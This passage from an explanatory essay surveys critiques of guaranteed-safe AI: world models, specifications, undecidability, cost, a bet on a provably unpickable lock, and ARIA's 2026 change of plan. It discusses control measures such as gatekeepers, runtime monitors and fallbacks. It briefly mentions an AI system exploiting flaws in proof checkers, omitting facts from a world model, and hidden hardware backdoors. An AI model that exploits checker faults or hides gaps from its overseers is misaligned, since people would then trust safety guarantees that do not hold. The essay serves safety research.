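A cautious model can also be useless, because if it allows for everything a person might do after reading a message, it allows for almost anything and supports no useful proof. One reader of the defence asked how anyone could write such a model of human psychology. Another called it ["risible"] to think that these models could be both true and informative.

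The objection is therefore strongest where harm depends on how human bodies or minds respond, and weaker for equipment such as power lines, which engineers already model well.

Dickson also expects any guarantee to cover only short periods. The defence accepts this but argues that short periods can be enough. With a Simplex fallback (Section 3), the verifier only needs to show before each step that the fallback could still recover afterwards. This suits a grid, where an overload appears within minutes, but not an AI system that plans new power stations, where a mistake may not show for ten years.

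The defence would add a runtime monitor that compares incoming data with the world model. The guarantee holds only if the model is right, and the monitor can test that. This answers an objection in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, where the reader who found the models laughable said that a monitor would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. If two lines failed in the same hour, which the model rules out, the monitor would detect it and could call a dispatcher, but if all three failed at once, the alarm would come too late.

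Another objection is that a customer can't tell whether a machine is the one the proof describes. It may contain a different chip or a hidden backdoor. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's revised plan of May 2026, still lists the problem among those that need further work.

### Can anyone write the specification?

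Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and former physicist, starts his argument with how engineers build things that must work the first time, such as an instrument for a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. These engineers know exactly what each part must do. For example, a sensor must report a measurement every few milliseconds within a stated error.

Nobody could have written such a specification for Jeff Bezos in 1994, because he and Amazon's staff had not yet invented the company's later business of renting out computing power. An AI system that could found and run companies would likewise be valuable because it would do things that nobody had thought of. Byrnes still thinks such a system would need at least as much rigorous engineering as the spacecraft, and that nobody yet knows how to provide it.

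The usual reply is that a specification can list only what the system must not do and leave open what it should do. Byrnes answers that nobody knows how to turn a rule such as "don't break the law" into mathematics either. Some prohibitions are much easier to formalize. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that it is simple to state formally that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials.

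General harmlessness is hard to specify even when an AI system acts only on other computers. Suppose an AI agent is allowed to send ordinary requests to other companies' servers, and one series of requests would trigger an unknown fault that wipes a hospital's records. To prove that the agent never sends that series, engineers would need a world model that includes the hospital's software and its fault. They could forbid all outside requests, but then the agent could do very little.

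A proved prohibition therefore limits one kind of harm and leaves the others without a bound. It can still be useful. For example, an agent that provably cannot reach the circuit breakers cannot cause a blackout by opening them.

### Does undecidability rule it out?

Some critics argue that verification is impossible in principle. They cite a result, going back to Alan Turing, that no program can decide for every other program whether it will ever do a certain thing.

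Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever open breaker 7. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code. If the checker returns "no", the program opens the breaker, and if it returns "yes", the program stops without opening it. The checker is wrong in both cases, so no such checker can exist.

But a gatekeeper can refuse any program that arrives without a valid proof, including the one in Turing's argument, so it does not have to decide whether every program is safe. Omohundro makes this reply, and adds that engineers should design systems so that they can prove them safe, instead of trying to verify existing ones. This answers the objection, but the gatekeeper would also refuse some safe programs that have no known proof. If those include the most useful ones, the approach is possible but rules out too much to be worthwhile.

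### Would people use the provable version?

Cost is central to the criticism from Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool with about a million users. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification as one method among several, but in the talk rejects three reasons for giving it a larger role in AI safety.

Some people hope to verify a model's learned weights directly. Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a small language model is far too large for this, and that proofs that ignore rounding are irrelevant to real computers. The point about size is similar to the conclusion in Section 6. The objection to verifying weights does not affect Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, because they would mostly deploy ordinary programs.

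Others rely on the three-part guarantee. Hatfield-Dodds argues that it only moves the problem, because the developer must now convince everyone that the world model matches the world, and would prefer that developers spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that every approach to safety relies on assumptions, and that this one writes them down. Writing them down helps, because a reviewer of the spare-lines proof can read "at most one change an hour" and ask about ice storms. But the reviewer still has to think of ice storms, and someone who listed the dangers to the grid might have thought of them too, with much less work.

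The remaining hope is that people will use verified software written by AI instead of AI that acts by itself. Hatfield-Dodds supports writing such software but expects people to keep using machine learning for what it does best, because verified software won't match it there. It is also easy to turn an AI tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and feeding each answer to a robot.

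Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance from replacing a neural network with an ordinary program. They think neural networks are powerful because they learn well, and that once a network has found a good method, an ordinary program can carry it out just as efficiently. They give no example close to the scale of a language model. To deal with do-it-yourself agents, they propose hardware that won't run unproved programs, but this works only if nearly every maker of powerful chips takes part.

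### What has happened since

In July 2024, *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) reported that many researchers expected AI to match a person with a PhD at proving theorems in about two years. Omohundro thought this would open the way to provably safe systems. The forecast about theorem proving came true, and by the autumn of 2026 AI systems had solved famous open problems and written the proofs in Lean (Section 6).

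Tegmark and Omohundro had explained why they expected fast progress. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ candidates for a proof, a search that finds a good halfway point has to try only 2⁵⁰ candidates for each half, which cuts the total from about 10³⁰ to about 2 × 10¹⁵. Language models turned out to be good at suggesting halfway points.

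This success removes the objection that proofs take too much human labour, at least for software with a clear specification. It also counts against Dickson's expectation that AI would give major help only once it was far beyond human experts. But Dickson had already accepted that AI would get better at proving, and considered modelling and specification harder. Researchers cannot use better theorem proving to find out how a new virus affects the body or to decide what an AI company director should be forbidden to do.

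It has also made one problem from Section 7 more pressing: an AI system may find and use faults in the proof checker. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* mentions a wager on the subject between its author and a colleague, and predicts that false proofs by AI will get past a quick review by experts.

Goldhaber and Omohundro also sketched a hopeful scenario in which AI would start rewriting the world's software with proofs in 2025 and security holes would rapidly disappear. That has not happened. Ammann wrote in May 2026 that the ability to verify software had not kept pace with AI's ability to write it. By then, AI had rebuilt a 16,000-line scientific toolkit, which would take a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proving, people will have to check the specifications and assumptions most carefully, which is much the same as what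 the critics had said.

### The lock that nobody can pick

Goldhaber and Omohundro's list of useful projects included a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds called it a "beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet that nobody would try, or that the lock would fail. Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

Hatfield-Dodds wins the bet at the end of 2026 unless someone has produced a formally verified lock design and built at least three locks that match it. The design must be public and allow at least a thousand different keys. If the locks exist by then, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick one, and Goldhaber wins if credible attempts fail.

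A lock is a good test because it is a small physical object with a simple purpose, yet it is still hard to specify. One reader asked whether a key with adjustable teeth and pressure sensors would count as a pick. Omohundro would separate the part that reads the key from the part that checks it, so that a thief could learn nothing about the right key by probing. A proof would still need a model of how metal bends, wears and transmits vibrations.

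Goldhaber later put the chance of winning below 10%, because no relevant physical project had started in the previous six months. At these stakes, the bet breaks even at 1 in 11, or about 9%. The two had announced no settlement when Goldhaber wrote, and the first deadline is the end of December 2026. If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody built the lock, that will show that the approach attracted less practical work than Goldhaber expected, but not that such a lock is impossible.

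### ARIA changes course

ARIA could have provided a much larger test with an £18 million award for machine-learning research, which its *Safeguarded AI* describes as going to a single non-profit body. It cancelled the award in November 2025, and the money went to proof tools instead. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that leading AI models had improved faster than expected, so many of the skills the money was meant to develop would probably arrive anyway.

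ARIA then dropped the planned second round of projects on physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper gives no protection against a model that anyone can download and run without one. Ammann took over from Dalrymple as director and published the revised plan in May 2026.

| | Plan of 2024 | Plan of May 2026 |
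|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Train AI systems that a verifier can handle | No separate research effort |
| First applications | Physical systems such as electricity grids | Cybersecurity |
| International aim | Agreement to use powerful AI only through gatekeepers | Agreement in time judged less likely, so the programme helps society withstand attacks and accidents |

The programme still promises free tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce verified software, and demonstrations on important systems. Dalrymple's favoured example in 2025 was a verified firewall to protect power grids and air traffic control from attacks over the internet. Ammann hopes to move on to physical systems as the tools mature. Engineers would verify each system's main controller, monitor and backup together. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann has not decided whether to invite more applications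 before then.

The revised plan offers guarantees for the programs, controllers and models that AI helps to build, but no bound on everything a general-purpose AI system might do. It also no longer includes a promise to make gatekeepers the normal way to use powerful AI.

This doesn't clearly support the critics, because ARIA gave the speed of AI progress as its reason and did not say that modelling the world had proved too hard. But the cancelled physical projects would have tested whether it was too hard. Cybersecurity is a much easier place to begin, since a computer's instructions can be described exactly and the 2017 helicopter trial had already shown that verified software could hold off attackers. Success there would be valuable, but it would be weak evidence that power lines can be modelled well enough for a proof, and even weaker evidence that people can.

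Ammann also admits that how much AI can help still depends on how reliable and well aligned it is. Although a checker can reject a bad proof from an untrustworthy AI system, it cannot detect that the system has left something out of the world model.

### What would change minds

Experience could settle the disagreement over world models. Engineers could publish a bound for an AI system running part of a real grid, then count its failures. Confirming a bound of 10⁻⁷ per hour by counting alone would take about 30 million failure-free hours, but failures would expose a bad bound much sooner. If the true rate were 10⁻⁵ per hour, a hundred such systems would have their first failure after about six weeks on average. Dickson would have reason to reconsider if bounds like this held through storms and equipment faults that the engineers had never seen, and so would the advocates if well-funded teams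 kept producing bounds that either failed or were too loose to permit any useful work.

The two sides disagree about specifications, in particular how much of the danger a list of prohibitions can cover. Serious accidents in which an AI agent obeyed every rule it was proved to follow would support Byrnes. The other side would gain support if someone formalized a broad rule, such as the duty not to deceive a customer, and determined attempts to find loopholes in it failed.

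Hatfield-Dodds's point about competition depends on what verified programs can do. If AI turned a driving network into a readable program that drove equally well and came with a proof, the main argument from cost would no longer hold. If no such program appears in the next few years, Tegmark and Omohundro can no longer blame a shortage of provers, because AI now proves theorems at an expert level.

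Their larger plan also needs chip makers and governments everywhere to block unproved programs. A perfect verifier would not bring that about, and ARIA's revised plan no longer depends on it. An enforceable agreement among the main chip-producing countries would revive the idea. Without one, a proof can limit what a particular system does, but anyone can avoid that limit by running a different system.
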